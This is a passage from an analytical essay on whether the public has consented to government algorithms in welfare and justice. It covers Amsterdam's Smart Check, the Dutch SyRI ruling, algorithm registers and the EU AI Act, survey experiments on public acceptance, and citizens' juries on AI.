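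The problem with a veto is that it protects whatever is already in place. When Amsterdam gave up Smart Check, it went back to its caseworkers and their biases. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that this was also a decision. Future applicants whom a better model would have left alone are also affected, but they don't know it and won't come to a meeting. Anke van der Vliet, who sat on the Participation Council, agrees that the old process discriminated and says the council had always said so. A veto over new systems would not have helped the council change that process.

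Somebody would also have to decide who counts as affected. Bail agents, whose trade SB 10 would have abolished, organised what was in effect a veto. Defendants who could not pay for their release had more at stake but much less money for a campaign. In a benefits system, honest recipients and taxpayers also have a legitimate interest in stopping fraud.

Even when the group is obvious, a few members may not speak for it, and fifteen people cannot show that 35,000 agree with them. In January 2024, Amsterdam's elected city council abolished the Participation Council, citing an evaluation that found it was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). This came two months after the alderman stopped Smart Check, which looks bad, but the decision does not link the two.

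The successor to Amsterdam's Participation Council has no veto. Under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), the city's executive appoints its six to twelve members and must consider their advice if it arrives on time, normally within six weeks, but need not follow it. Former members of the Participation Council cannot join. The city wants to give new people a turn, but the rule also excludes everyone who studied Smart Check for the old council.

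The executive has at least taken more responsibility. It promised, in a reply to the city's auditors (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen*, 2023), to change its rules to require its own approval for high-risk algorithms, and to discuss with the city council how to deal with bias. These changes would make clear which politicians had approved a system, but they would give applicants no more say.

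People who can only advise on a proposal or veto it cannot choose which problem the city works on. Van der Vliet and other advocates thought living costs and the burden of documenting every change in circumstances mattered more than better fraud detection. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people entitled to assistance who had not applied.

The power to force a public decision would probably work better than a full veto. If a body representing affected people refused a system, officials could not use it on real cases until the elected council voted to go ahead. Before voting, councillors would have to see the refusal and the error rates of both the algorithm and the process it would replace. The majority could still overrule the group, which is a serious weakness when the group is small and unpopular, but it would have to do so openly and give its reasons. Under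 this rule, the Participation Council's letter would have blocked the Amsterdam pilot until the elected councillors had voted on Smart Check. Instead, they heard about it a year later.

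## Does a law count as consent, and what must the public be told?

Amsterdam ran Smart Check on real applicants without a vote by its elected councillors. That is troubling on the usual account of public consent, in which voters elect a legislature and the legislature passes a law giving an agency the power to act. On this account, nobody needs to ask benefit claimants about a fraud model, because they had their say at the last election. Robodebt failed even this test, since Parliament had never passed a law allowing income averaging.

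German constitutional law applies the usual account more strictly than most legal systems do. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, explains that the state may interfere with a person's freedom or property only if a statute explicitly allows it. The official who interferes must also have been appointed with the consent of a government that Parliament put in office. Private bodies can exercise public power only with a specific justification, such as expertise that the state lacks.

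The first requirement is easy to apply to software because someone can look for the statute. The second is harder to apply because a program holds no office. If an agency's own staff built the model, as DWP's did, the chain of appointment can run through them. If a company decided how much each fact counts, as Northpointe did with COMPAS, people no government appointed have helped shape the decision.

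American agencies also get their powers from statutes, often very broad ones. In *The Automated Administrative State*, Calo and Citron (2021) argue that the justification for giving unelected agencies so much power is their expertise and ability to adapt quickly. In their view, agencies that automate give up both, which weakens the case for their authority. Calo and Citron do not oppose agencies using modern technology, but think an agency should adopt a tool only if it strengthens those qualities.

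This argument is stronger against an agency that buys a system its own staff cannot explain than against one that builds and tests its own. By the end of its pilot, Amsterdam probably knew more about Smart Check's mistakes than most cities know about their caseworkers' mistakes. But expertise is only the reason for delegating. A legislature still has to decide to delegate, and it matters how much it knows when it does.

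### A law that nobody voted against

SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) is a good test of the usual account because the Dutch government had an explicit statute for it. SyRI linked the records of municipalities, the tax authority, benefits agencies and other bodies to find people worth investigating for fraud involving benefits, taxes or labour law.

Officials were comparing people's data to detect fraud before the SyRI law took effect in January 2014. The Hague District Court (2020) traced the practice back to projects such as Waterproof, which began in 2005 and compared water consumption with the declared living arrangements of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. Between 2008 and 2014, 22 anti-fraud projects used SyRI or its precursors. The government was therefore largely asking Parliament to approve something that officials already did.

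The data protection authority and the Council of State, which advises on bills and also hears cases, both objected that the proposals hardly limited the personal data SyRI could collect, according to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021). The government largely ignored them, and Parliament passed the law without debate. Hendrickx and Wisman, who belonged to organisations that later sued over SyRI, write in *The SyRI Victory* (2020) that no politician voted against the law.

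A unanimous vote looks like very strong authorisation. But Parliament had settled only the broadest of the choices that SyRI involved.

| Choice | Who made it | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| What SyRI was for | Parliament, in the statute | Everyone |
| Which 17 categories of data it could use | The government, in a decree | Everyone |
| When and where to run it | The agencies taking part, with the minister's approval | Anyone who read the Government Gazette |
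| Which facts were suspicious, how many points each earned, and the threshold | The ministry and the agencies | Only officials |

The choices in the last row determined who came under suspicion. The government published a few examples of suspicious facts, such as a bank balance that grew sharply within a year or several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood. It told the court that each fact added points and that rarer facts added more, but it did not disclose the model.

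Even that small disclosure raises the question of whether the score gave points for facts that were rare but not evidence of fraud. Suppose one honest recipient in 1,000 rents several garages, and so does one fraudster in 1,000. Renting several garages would then be rare but useless for detecting fraud. A fact true of 5% of honest recipients and 50% of fraudsters would be far better evidence, yet a score based on rarity alone would give it fewer points. The officials may have allowed for this, since rarity was only one factor in the points, but no outsider could check.

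Members of Parliament could not check either, because the government refused to give them the details. It feared that they would become public and help fraudsters escape detection. Locke's complaint about legislatures that hand on their lawmaking power fits this case rather well, because Parliament left the data to be specified by decree, and the decree left the risk model to officials, who kept it secret from Parliament.

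### Why the statute was not enough

Several civil society groups, a trade union federation and two well-known writers challenged the law. In February 2020 the court ruled that the provisions on SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A government may interfere with that right if the interference has a basis in law, serves a legitimate purpose, and goes no further than is necessary in a democratic society.

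The court agreed with the government that fraud was a serious problem, citing €153 million in social security fraud alone, and that the state should use new technology against it. The claimants argued that SyRI's projects had produced nothing, but the court held that the government did not have to prove in advance that the system worked. The law therefore failed for reasons unrelated to its purpose or SyRI's performance.

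The SyRI law failed because nobody outside the government could verify what SyRI did. Officials did not have to tell people that SyRI had processed their data or produced a risk report about them, and they could keep the report for two years. The state confirmed that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. Because the court could not see the model, it could not tell whether the safeguards were enough to stop SyRI from linking suspicion to poverty or an immigrant background. Each agency judged for itself whether its data were necessary, and no independent body assessed a whole project beforehand. A steering group advised the minister, but its members came from organisations with an interest in catching fraud.

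The secrecy affected who could sue. The court turned away the two writers because they had shown no concrete sign that SyRI had processed their data, though a person whom SyRI had checked and cleared had no way to find out. The court also turned away the National Client Participation Council, a statutory body that represents benefit recipients, because it had no legal personality. The case went ahead only because Dutch law lets interest groups sue on behalf of the public.

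Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius say the ruling had limited immediate effects because it depended on this one system's circumstances. The court dismissed the claimants' other demands, including publication of two projects' risk models. It also left room for some secrecy, since it objected to the lack of insight into the model "without further legal safeguards to compensate". An independent reviewer with full access might have been such a safeguard.

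That seems a sensible compromise. The government's fear that people would game the system is reasonable for some facts, since a person who knows about the check on bank balances can move her money. It is much less reasonable for facts people cannot easily change, such as their age. It also does not explain why a few judges or members of Parliament could not have examined the model in confidence.

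The state did not appeal. Rotterdam had stopped using SyRI before the judgment. Hendrickx and Wisman describe how union members and volunteers handed out leaflets and held a neighbourhood meeting, and how the mayor ended the city's use of the system in July 2019. Residents could put pressure on a mayor in a way they could not with a national statute.

Privacy First, one of the groups that had sued, notes that the lower house passed a new bill on data sharing between public bodies on 17 December 2020, the day the inquiry into the childcare allowance published *Unprecedented injustice*. Appelman, Fahy and van Hoboken (2021), in *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights*, called the bill "arguably more invasive" than SyRI. The Senate at least took three and a half years over it, approving it in June 2024, whereas the SyRI law had passed without debate. Security Management's *Senaat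 stemt in met Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* reports that the law sets strict conditions for four existing partnerships, whose work includes fighting organised crime and money laundering.

### Policy made by buying software

Many systems never come before a legislature because agencies simply buy them. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, argue that such purchases can make policy without anyone treating them as policy. The Regulatory Review's *Procuring the Algorithmic State With Better Policy Analysis* summarises one of their examples, a state that used a commercial sentencing tool. Mulligan and Bamberger found no clear sign that the state had discussed whether sentences should take account of gender, an important policy question that the vendor appears to have decided. In Pennsylvania, by contrast, the sentencing commission had to publicly defend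 its use of gender.

Under administrative law, an American agency making a substantive rule is supposed to give reasons and avoid arbitrary choices. When it buys software, it mostly has to follow contracting rules, which cover things like price and fair competition between bidders. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to make the policy choices in software politically visible, so that the public and elected politicians can respond to them. They also propose "contestable design", which means letting officials see and change the settings that involve value judgements. Officials at a benefits agency with such a system would see the threshold and its consequences on a screen, instead of inheriting the vendor's default.

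Some American cities and counties have gone further by requiring a vote before their agencies buy surveillance technology. Under Seattle's 2017 ordinance, a department must describe the technology in an impact report, hear from the public and get the city council's approval. Young, Katell and Krafft found in *Municipal Surveillance Regulation and Algorithmic Accountability* (2019) that the ordinance produced detailed descriptions of the technologies, but that in notable cases city employees did not recognise that a technology relied on algorithms or machine learning. If a department doesn't know that a product has a threshold, the council can hardly vote on it.

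In 2023, San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board opposed a police plan for streetlight cameras and licence plate readers, and the city council approved the plan anyway. But the board made elected politicians overrule it in public, which Amsterdam's Participation Council never achieved. The following year, San Diego's council loosened the ordinance. Reviewing every technology a city owns is a lot of work, and a council that has to vote on hundreds will probably not read about each one carefully.

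These ordinances were written mostly with police technology in mind, so software that scores benefit claims may not count as surveillance. A rule that depends on a purchase can also miss software that an agency gets in another way, such as through a free trial or a new feature in an existing product. Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government?* asks how local governments can review AI proposals that bypass the usual bidding process. A better rule would require a vote when an agency first uses a system to make or guide decisions about people, however the agency obtained it.

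### What governments publish

People who vote on a system or might object to it need information about it. Several governments now require or encourage authorities to publish some of this information. An algorithm register is a public list of the automated decision systems an authority uses. An impact assessment is a written study of whom a system could harm and how, ideally done before the system is introduced.

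| | What authorities publish | When |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch Algorithm Register | What a system is for, whether it is in use, and which impact assessments exist | No fixed time; the register opened in 2022 without a legal duty to publish |
| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Why an authority uses a tool, how it works, its data, its risks and the role of staff | During a public pilot or once in use |
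| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | The results of a questionnaire that rates a system's impact from one to four | Before the system goes into use |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | An entry in an EU database, with a summary of the likely effects on fundamental rights | Before first use |

Compliance is patchy. In the Dutch register, Amsterdam has left the impact assessment field empty for at least four systems that it classes as "impactful" and still uses. One compares faces when people register with the city, to catch anyone posing as someone they resemble. Residents cannot tell whether an empty field means that nobody did an assessment or only that nobody recorded it. The city does keep retired systems on the list, including Smart Check, which is marked as out of use and listed with the three assessments it went through.

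The British government made its algorithmic transparency standard mandatory for central government departments in 2024, through policy, not statute. The public repository held only 33 records in January 2025, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee. Departments have published more since, but a record can omit the most important details. DWP's entry for its advances model, for example, leaves out the threshold.

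Canada's directive has two advantages. Federal departments must publish the assessment before the system affects anyone, and a human must make the final decision if the system scores three or four. But departments fill in the questionnaire themselves, which has a worrying similarity to SyRI's agencies judging their own need for data, though systems with higher scores also need expert review. Departments had published only a few dozen assessments by 2025, whereas a federal register that opened that November listed more than 400 AI systems. Many of those systems make no decisions about people, so the gap does not measure non-compliance, but a Canadian who reads the assessments will learn about only a small part of the AI the government uses.

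The EU AI Act, a regulation passed in 2024, imposes the strongest duties on paper. It classes many public uses as high-risk, including systems that assess whether people are entitled to benefits. Before first using one, a public body must assess its impact on fundamental rights, send the results to a regulator and register its use of the system. People affected by certain decisions can demand an explanation of the system's role and the main reasons for the decision. Register entries for policing, migration and border control are not public.

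These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and both the European Parliament and the member states' governments backed 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems of this kind. The Act as passed gave public authorities until August 2030 to comply for systems they already had. A Dutch or German claimant may therefore wait years for an explanation of a model already used to assess her.

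The Act also covers only AI, and its definition excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Robodebt's averaging formula would almost certainly have fallen outside it. SyRI might have too, if the state was right to describe it as a simple decision tree. Canada's directive is better on this point because it applies to automated decisions made with any technology, and a claimant who receives a false debt has no reason to care what kind of software produced it.

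### Telling the person concerned

Registers are useful to journalists, campaigners and legislators, but a woman who has just asked for a benefit advance is unlikely to look through one. If she did, she would not learn whether a model had selected her. She needs a notice addressed to her that arrives early enough for her to act on it. Similarly, the Hague court did not treat an announcement in the Government Gazette as a substitute for telling people about their own data.

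*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a September report by the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, found that people often do not know when AI affects them and called the existing law "patchy and confused". The committee received over 70 written submissions and held ten hearings. One submission, Privacy International's *Response to the inquiry of the UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* (2025), complained that the government had spent nearly a decade missing chances to create a legal basis for AI tools while continuing to deploy them.

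The committee wants a dedicated AI Bill, a ban on the most dangerous uses and a single regulator. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), its chair, Alex Sobel, said the fundamental aim was for people to know when AI is used in decisions that affect them and to have redress if something goes wrong. In *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, Rijo (2026) counts 20 recommendations, including duties on the companies that develop AI as well as those that use it. Such duties could also help public authorities, because a council cannot explain a model to its residents if the vendor will not explain it to the council.

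The committee can only make recommendations. A new regulator with the power to inspect the models that departments keep secret could provide the independent check that SyRI lacked, although having one would not itself count as consent. The regulator could tell Parliament how many people DWP's model wrongly selects and whether the threshold is reasonable, without publishing anything that would help a fraudster.

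## What do surveys and experiments show people will accept?

Survey data support the joint committee's finding that people often do not know when AI affects them. *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reports a survey of 3,513 UK residents conducted in late 2024. Of these, 93% had heard of driverless cars, but only 18% had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for benefits such as Universal Credit. Asked about this use of AI, 59% were concerned, up from 44% two years earlier. Most of them had probably just learned about it from the questionnaire.

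Surveys can measure acceptance but not legitimacy. They can still show what people object to, and experiments can isolate the effect of each feature of a system by changing one at a time.

### How people react to the drawbacks

Wuttke and colleagues use their theory of delegation to predict that early acceptance may not last. A government wants a capable agent, but the more an agent's abilities exceed the government's, the harder the agent is to supervise or overrule. With AI, they expect that people will be unable to assess how the system decides, the state will come to depend on it, and nobody will be able to contest its decisions effectively. They call the likely result "failure by success". Faster service wins people over, so the government uses AI more widely, until people notice that they have lost control.

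The researchers tested reactions to these difficulties on 1,201 UK adults, paid participants recruited through the website Prolific, and analysed answers from 1,198. Each person read three short descriptions of how a country might process tax returns, decide benefit applications and set bail. Each description had five versions, and participants saw one at random. They then rated statements such as "we are losing control over the important decisions of government" from 1 to 7.

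| What people read | Trust in government | Sense of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| AI, with benefits only | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| AI, with benefits, but the state depends on it | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| AI, with benefits, but people cannot effectively contest it | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| AI, with benefits, but nobody can see how it decides | 2.7 | 5.4 |

People who read only about AI's benefits trusted the government more but felt slightly less in control. Reading about any one of the drawbacks more than cancelled the gain in trust. It also raised the sense of losing control by 0.84 to 0.89 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary), compared with 0.25 for reading about the benefits alone. Between 66% and 71% of people who read about a drawback wanted the state to use less AI.

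The wording probably explains some of this. The benefits office run by officials takes four to six weeks to process a standard application and sometimes makes mistakes, whereas the favourable AI version often approves simple claims within a day and has no faults. The versions with drawbacks present serious failures as facts, such as a tax authority "at the mercy of the AI system". In one of them, "an anonymous machine" makes the most important tax decisions, and participants then had to say whether "anonymous forces beyond my control" make the decisions that affect their lives.

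The experiment also lacks a version in which human officials have the same faults, so it can't show whether people disliked AI or would dislike any office that kept its criteria secret and made appeals hopeless. The Dutch tax authority treated parents terribly even with a good deal of human involvement. Still, the descriptions are plausible, since many people whom MiDAS accused found out too late to appeal.

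The effects on trust were not quite as robust across the three policy areas as Wuttke and colleagues say. In the benefits case, trust fell clearly only when nobody could see how the AI decided. The falls for the other two drawbacks were small enough to be due to chance, perhaps because people already had less trust in a government with such a slow benefits office.

### Errors, oversight and stakes

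Waldman and Martin (2022), in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, asked more directly about legitimacy, in the sense of acceptance. They recruited paid American participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed each 30 short descriptions of government decisions. One group of 294 rated decisions by a computer program, and another of 305 rated decisions by humans. Participants used a slider, scored from −100 to +100, to rate how far they agreed that "This decision is legitimate".

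The descriptions varied the decision, the share of mistakes, and whether the organisation told citizens about the program or hired someone to oversee it.

| What varied | Highest average rating | Lowest average rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | +18, with 10% wrong | −26, with 50% wrong | 43 |
| Oversight | +9, with a human overseer | −26, with neither notice nor an overseer | 35 |
| Decision | +2, for repairing potholes | −13, for releasing prisoners on parole | 15 |

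The stakes of a decision mattered less than mistakes and human oversight. With a human overseer, the type of decision no longer made a significant difference. Just telling citizens about the program raised its average rating to −4, a large improvement but still negative.

Having an overseer, rather than notice alone, raised a program's rating about as much as cutting its error rate by ten percentage points. The description gave the error rate and then said that the organisation hires a professional to oversee the decision. It did not say that the overseer corrected anything, but participants may have reasonably assumed that the errors would fall. One version of the wording calls this person a "privacy professional", who would have no obvious expertise in parole.

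People approve of human oversight because they expect it to work, but evidence from Virginia and Kentucky suggests they expect too much of it. A department could therefore increase public acceptance of an algorithm by appointing an overseer who never changes its decisions.

Other research also finds that people want humans involved. In a 2020 German experiment by Starke and Lünich, reviewed in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), people saw AI as more legitimate when it supported human decisions than when it replaced them, and consistently saw fully autonomous decisions as illegitimate. In the Ada Lovelace survey, one of people's main concerns was relying on technology over professional judgement.

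### Claimants and everyone else

Few participants in a general survey will ever face the system it asks about. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) compared benefit claimants with non-claimants in three experiments with 3,249 participants in the United States and Britain. In the first two, participants rated their preference from 0 to 100 between a public servant and an AI program that was usually faster but wrongly rejected more applications.

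Americans, who read that the normal wait was eight weeks, would accept about 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved. Britons, who read that it was four weeks, would accept 5 points. A week is an eighth of the American wait and a quarter of the British one, so both groups would accept about the same increase for the same proportional cut. A government therefore cannot treat either figure as a fixed measure of how many more wrongful rejections the public would accept to save a week. People may also have misunderstood the error rates. If officials wrongly reject 30 applicants in every 100, "5% more" could mean 35 or 31.5.

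The comparison between groups is more reliable. Claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let AI decide, by 5.9 points in the American study and 5.7 in the British one. These gaps are modest, but they would barely show in the average of a general survey. Claimants made up about a fifth of the American sample, so their greater reluctance lowered the average by only 1.2 points.

Non-claimants also misjudged what claimants wanted. In the British study, the researchers paid people three pence for each guess that came close to the other group's average. Non-claimants still overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI by 4.2 points, while claimants' guesses about non-claimants were off by less than one. Having claimed benefits in the past or knowing a current claimant made no detectable difference. A legislator may therefore misjudge how claimants would feel about a system, even with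 good intentions and some experience of the benefits system.

The third experiment asked people to choose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants cared almost as much as non-claimants about accuracy but only about half as much about speed, although they are the ones who have to wait. Governments tend to advertise speed, and the description that raised trust in Wuttke and colleagues' experiment emphasized it heavily. Promises of faster decisions may therefore appeal mostly to non-claimants.

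The Ada Lovelace Institute found that people on lower incomes were less positive about AI, even after accounting for other differences. Similarly, *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* cites a 2020 global survey in which 47% of business and government executives were enthusiastic about AI decision-making, compared with 35% of manufacturing and service workers.

### Where the findings clash

High stakes do not always make people reluctant to accept AI. In the Ada Lovelace survey, people saw more benefit than cause for concern in AI that assesses cancer risk from a scan. This may be because a scan is meant to help the patient, whereas a model used in welfare decisions can leave a claimant with less money. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that favours wider use of AI, also notes in *What the UK thinks about AI* that people are more positive about well-defined uses with tangible benefits.

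Acceptance also depends on whom people expect a system to be used on. Facial recognition in policing concerned only 39% of the public, but 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people. An average that looks like broad acceptance can come largely from people who expect the police to use the technology on others.

The evidence on appeals conflicts too. In the Ada Lovelace survey, 65% of people said that procedures for appealing AI decisions would make them more comfortable. But Dong and colleagues told some of their British participants that claimants could appeal to a human, and although these participants believed an appeal was possible, it made no significant difference to their preferences. People give nothing up by endorsing a safeguard in a survey, so the experiment is better evidence of whether a promised appeal changes minds. Wuttke and colleagues found that people reacted strongly when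 there was no effective appeal. People may take a right of appeal for granted and react only when they learn that it is missing or useless.

Whether people prefer humans to software depends on how researchers ask. In a study by Dong and colleagues, British participants slightly favoured public servants even when the AI was equally fast and accurate. Waldman and Martin did not make participants choose between the two. Their participants rated human decisions at −9 on average, below programs with a human overseer and well above programs with neither notice nor oversight. They also penalised humans more heavily than programs for each extra mistake.

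Demand for rules and explanations is more consistent. In the Ada Lovelace survey, 72% said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the previous survey, and 61% said the same of information on how AI had reached a decision about them. According to NatCen, the research organisation whose panel supplied the participants, people across the political spectrum want regulation. A report covered in *Citizens want the benefits of AI, but they also want to know* (Hale, 2026) also found that the public wants more insight into how governments use AI. But the survey figures don't show how many people would actually be comfortable, since someone who strongly opposes a fraud model could truthfully say that a law would make her feel a little better about it.

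### What people might do in practice

Participants in these experiments did not risk losing a benefit payment or spending a night in jail. People may express reluctance in a questionnaire that they would never act on. In Amsterdam, for instance, no applicant opted out of Smart Check. Someone who is relaxed about a hypothetical fraud check may also feel differently when a real one stops her rent money.

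Opinions may also change as people get used to AI. If Wuttke and colleagues' "failure by success" theory is right, people will become less accepting as they learn about the drawbacks. They might instead stop noticing the systems. There is little sign so far that familiarity makes people more accepting in Britain, where 40% had used chatbots such as ChatGPT by late 2024 and concern about AI in benefits had still risen. But using a chatbot is not much like having software assess a benefit claim. The rise doesn't confirm the theory either, because few people knew about the benefits systems and so could hardly have been won over by them first.

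If acceptance does grow with use, a government could introduce a system without asking the public and point to favourable polls a few years later. Those polls would be weak evidence of consent, because people would have got used to a system they never had a chance to refuse.

Opinions of the government can also affect how people answer survey questions about its use of AI. In October 2026, YouGov's *How much, if at all, would you trust an AI chatbot* (2026) asked Americans about a federal chatbot that would answer questions about public services. Their answers could reflect views of chatbots or of the federal government, and don't show whether they would let AI decide their claims. Views of the government can shift quickly. AP-NORC (2026) found that the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, while the share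 of Democrats fell from 72% to 41%. Support for a government AI system could rise or fall with these views, even if the software stayed the same.

### Why officials should still ask

Waldman and Martin point out that unelected authorities need people to comply willingly, and cite research showing that people are more likely to accept a decision that goes against them if they think the process was fair. Dong and colleagues warn that people who fear a false accusation of fraud may not apply for benefits they need. A department that saves money on fraud checks but deters eligible people from claiming has not clearly succeeded. In Dong and colleagues' British study, the programs that people were least willing to accept also reduced their trust in the government the most, though this is only a correlation.

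Low acceptance is also a useful warning, and officials can learn more from it than from high acceptance. Approval from people who have never heard of a system and will never be subject to it is hardly evidence that the system treats anyone well. Objections from claimants may reveal a fault that officials have missed, as the Participation Council's did in Amsterdam. Some objections will be mistaken, but officials can check for that by publishing the error rates of both the software and the staff it would replace, then asking again.

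They should also survey enough claimants to report that group's answers separately. DWP could tell people who have recently requested an advance how many honest applicants its fraud model delays, then ask whether they would accept the model.

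## Can a citizens' assembly consent on everyone's behalf?

A survey can give respondents about a paragraph on how a fraud model works, while a citizens' assembly can give its members several days to learn about it. In *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, Frazier (2026) notes that polls give only a broad idea of which AI rules the public would support. The remark introduces an interview with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, who comments on the growing interest in other ways to bring about change.

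An assembly's organisers usually invite people at random. From those who accept, they draw a group that matches the population on traits such as age, sex and education. Amsterdam's Participation Council did not use a lottery. Members question expert witnesses, discuss the evidence in small groups with a facilitator, and vote on recommendations. Small assemblies are often called citizens' juries. The OECD had counted almost 600 assemblies by November 2021, on subjects from drug policy to biodiversity, according to DemNext's *AI governance*.

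### An accurate answer or an explained one

In 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, and a patient safety research centre at the University of Manchester jointly commissioned two citizens' juries. The ICO was preparing guidance on how to explain AI decisions to the people they affect. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports that 18 people met in Manchester and another 18 in Coventry, for five days each. Both juries considered whether AI decisions should be explainable even if that makes them less accurate.

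The jurors heard from four experts, including one who argued for accuracy and one who argued for explanations. They then chose between three invented systems in each of four situations.

| Votes from 36 jurors | 75% accurate, full explanation | 85% accurate, partial explanation | 95% accurate, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
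| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Jurors thought a patient mainly needed the right diagnosis or kidney, and could hear the reasons later. One group compared a kidney match to a lottery: "you just need to know that you won". Jurors cared less about accuracy in recruitment, because they doubted a job has one best applicant. In recruitment and policing, they wanted explanations so people could challenge a decision, do better next time, or check for bias.

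No juror wanted explanations in every setting. Unlike the people who favoured explanations in the Ada Lovelace survey, the jurors had to give up accuracy to get them, so their answers are better evidence of how much they valued explanations.

The organisers invented the error rates, though. To make the options distinct, they had the fully explained system misdiagnose 25 of 100 stroke patients and the unexplained one 5. ICO's *Project explAIn* (2019) acknowledges that some experts consider the trade-off between accuracy and explanation false, and that the juries arguably heard too much about accuracy and too little about how such systems can fail. If the explained system had made two extra mistakes instead of 20, many jurors might have voted differently.

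The choice of witnesses may also have affected the votes. In the medical scenarios, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker at a stroke charity. In the other two scenarios, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems, but not from a rejected applicant or an offender.

van der Veer and colleagues conclude that the law should not entitle people to an explanation in all circumstances. That may be right for kidneys, but it is a poor guide to benefits. A fraud check has more in common with the policing scenario, since it relies on past human judgements and the person may want to contest the result. Even in the kidney scenario, 13 of the 36 jurors thought it at least fairly important for the patient to receive an explanation. A majority that is happy to go without one has no obvious right to give it up for them.

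The ICO discussed the results with industry, and jurors met policymakers at a workshop in May 2019, according to HeRC, a health research centre in Manchester. The ICO and the Alan Turing Institute then produced guidance telling organisations to take account of the context when they explain a decision, which is much what the jurors had said.

The juries influenced how organisations explain AI decisions, but they did not consent to any system. All three options were automated, so jurors could not vote to leave the decision to a doctor or a police officer. An Australian jury in 2023 got a better question, because it allowed them to refuse. According to *Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods*, they were asked "under what circumstances, if any", the country's health systems should use AI to detect or diagnose disease.

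### How well a small group stands in for a large one

The two British juries saw the same materials and heard the same experts but disagreed about recruitment. Manchester's jurors split evenly, with six votes for each system, while 14 of Coventry's 18 chose the middle one. Randomly dividing the 36 votes into two groups of 18 would produce a difference this large about once in 57 tries. One such result is less surprising when there are four scenarios to compare, but discussion may also have pulled each jury in its own direction.

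Small juries can also misrepresent the public by chance. Suppose 60% of adults would support a fraud model after hearing the evidence. A random jury of 18 would still have a majority against it about 13% of the time, and would tie another 13% of the time. With 100 members, the chance of a majority against it falls below 2%.

Enlarging an assembly makes it more likely to include minorities, but they can still be outvoted. If 4% of adults depend on a benefit, a jury of 18 drawn purely at random has a 48% chance of including none of them. An assembly of 100 would include about four, and the other 96 could easily outvote them. Organisers can reserve extra seats for claimants so that the other members at least hear from them. This is worth doing because Dong and colleagues found that non-claimants misjudge what claimants want.

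These calculations assume a true lottery, but the organisers of the British juries advertised for jurors instead, mostly on a job website. They picked 36 of the 451 applicants to match the census and the range of opinion in a national survey about automated decisions. Each juror received £500. Matching on known traits helps, but people who answer an advertisement for a week of paid discussion may differ from the rest of the public in ways nobody measured.

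Taiwan came closer to a lottery in 2024, when its government wanted to stop scammers from using deepfakes, or realistic AI fakes of real people, in online advertisements. According to Tang, the government texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what the country should do. The organisers chose 447 volunteers to mirror the population. They met online in groups of about ten, and each member had to persuade the rest of the group before their idea could go further. Software helped run the discussions and combined the proposals.

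The participants proposed labelling unsigned advertisements as probable scams, making platforms liable for losses from unsolicited deepfakes, and slowing down services that did not comply. About 85% of them agreed, and a law passed with support from several parties. The result is impressive, but the question was fairly easy because hardly anyone sympathises with scammers and the government was proposing to regulate other people's software. An assembly on benefit fraud would have to decide how much of the burden of mistakes should fall on taxpayers and how much on claimants, and might ask a department to give up a tool it likes.

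### The people outside the room

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, argues that people chosen by lot can represent the public as legitimately as elected politicians do. In her book *Open Democracy* (2020), she points out that a lottery gives everyone the same chance of being chosen, whereas elections favour people who stand out. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) applies the idea to AI. On the podcast *Scaling Laws* in October 2026, Landemore argues that elected officials, experts and AI companies should not settle the purpose and limits of AI by themselves.

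The philosopher Cristina Lafont made the best-known objection in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). A random group resembles the public when it first meets, but its members then spend days learning and arguing, and some change their minds, as the process intends. By the end, the group's opinions may no longer match the public's. A resident who disagrees with the result cannot tell whether the discussion would have persuaded her or left her in the minority. If the result binds her anyway, she has to defer blindly to people she did not choose and cannot remove.

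One British juror, in Coventry, said afterwards, "now I feel like quite an expert", according to the Jefferson Center's *Citizens Juries on Artificial Intelligence*. Both juries also wrote a statement to their neighbours about the experience, but reading it would not make the neighbours feel like experts.

Landemore's point about equal chances does not fully answer this. Stone and Mittelstadt ask for roughly equal influence over a decision, but a lottery only gives people an equal chance of having influence. In a country of 50 million adults, each has a 1 in 500,000 chance of getting one of 100 seats. Once the seats are filled, those 100 people have a great deal of influence and everyone else has none.

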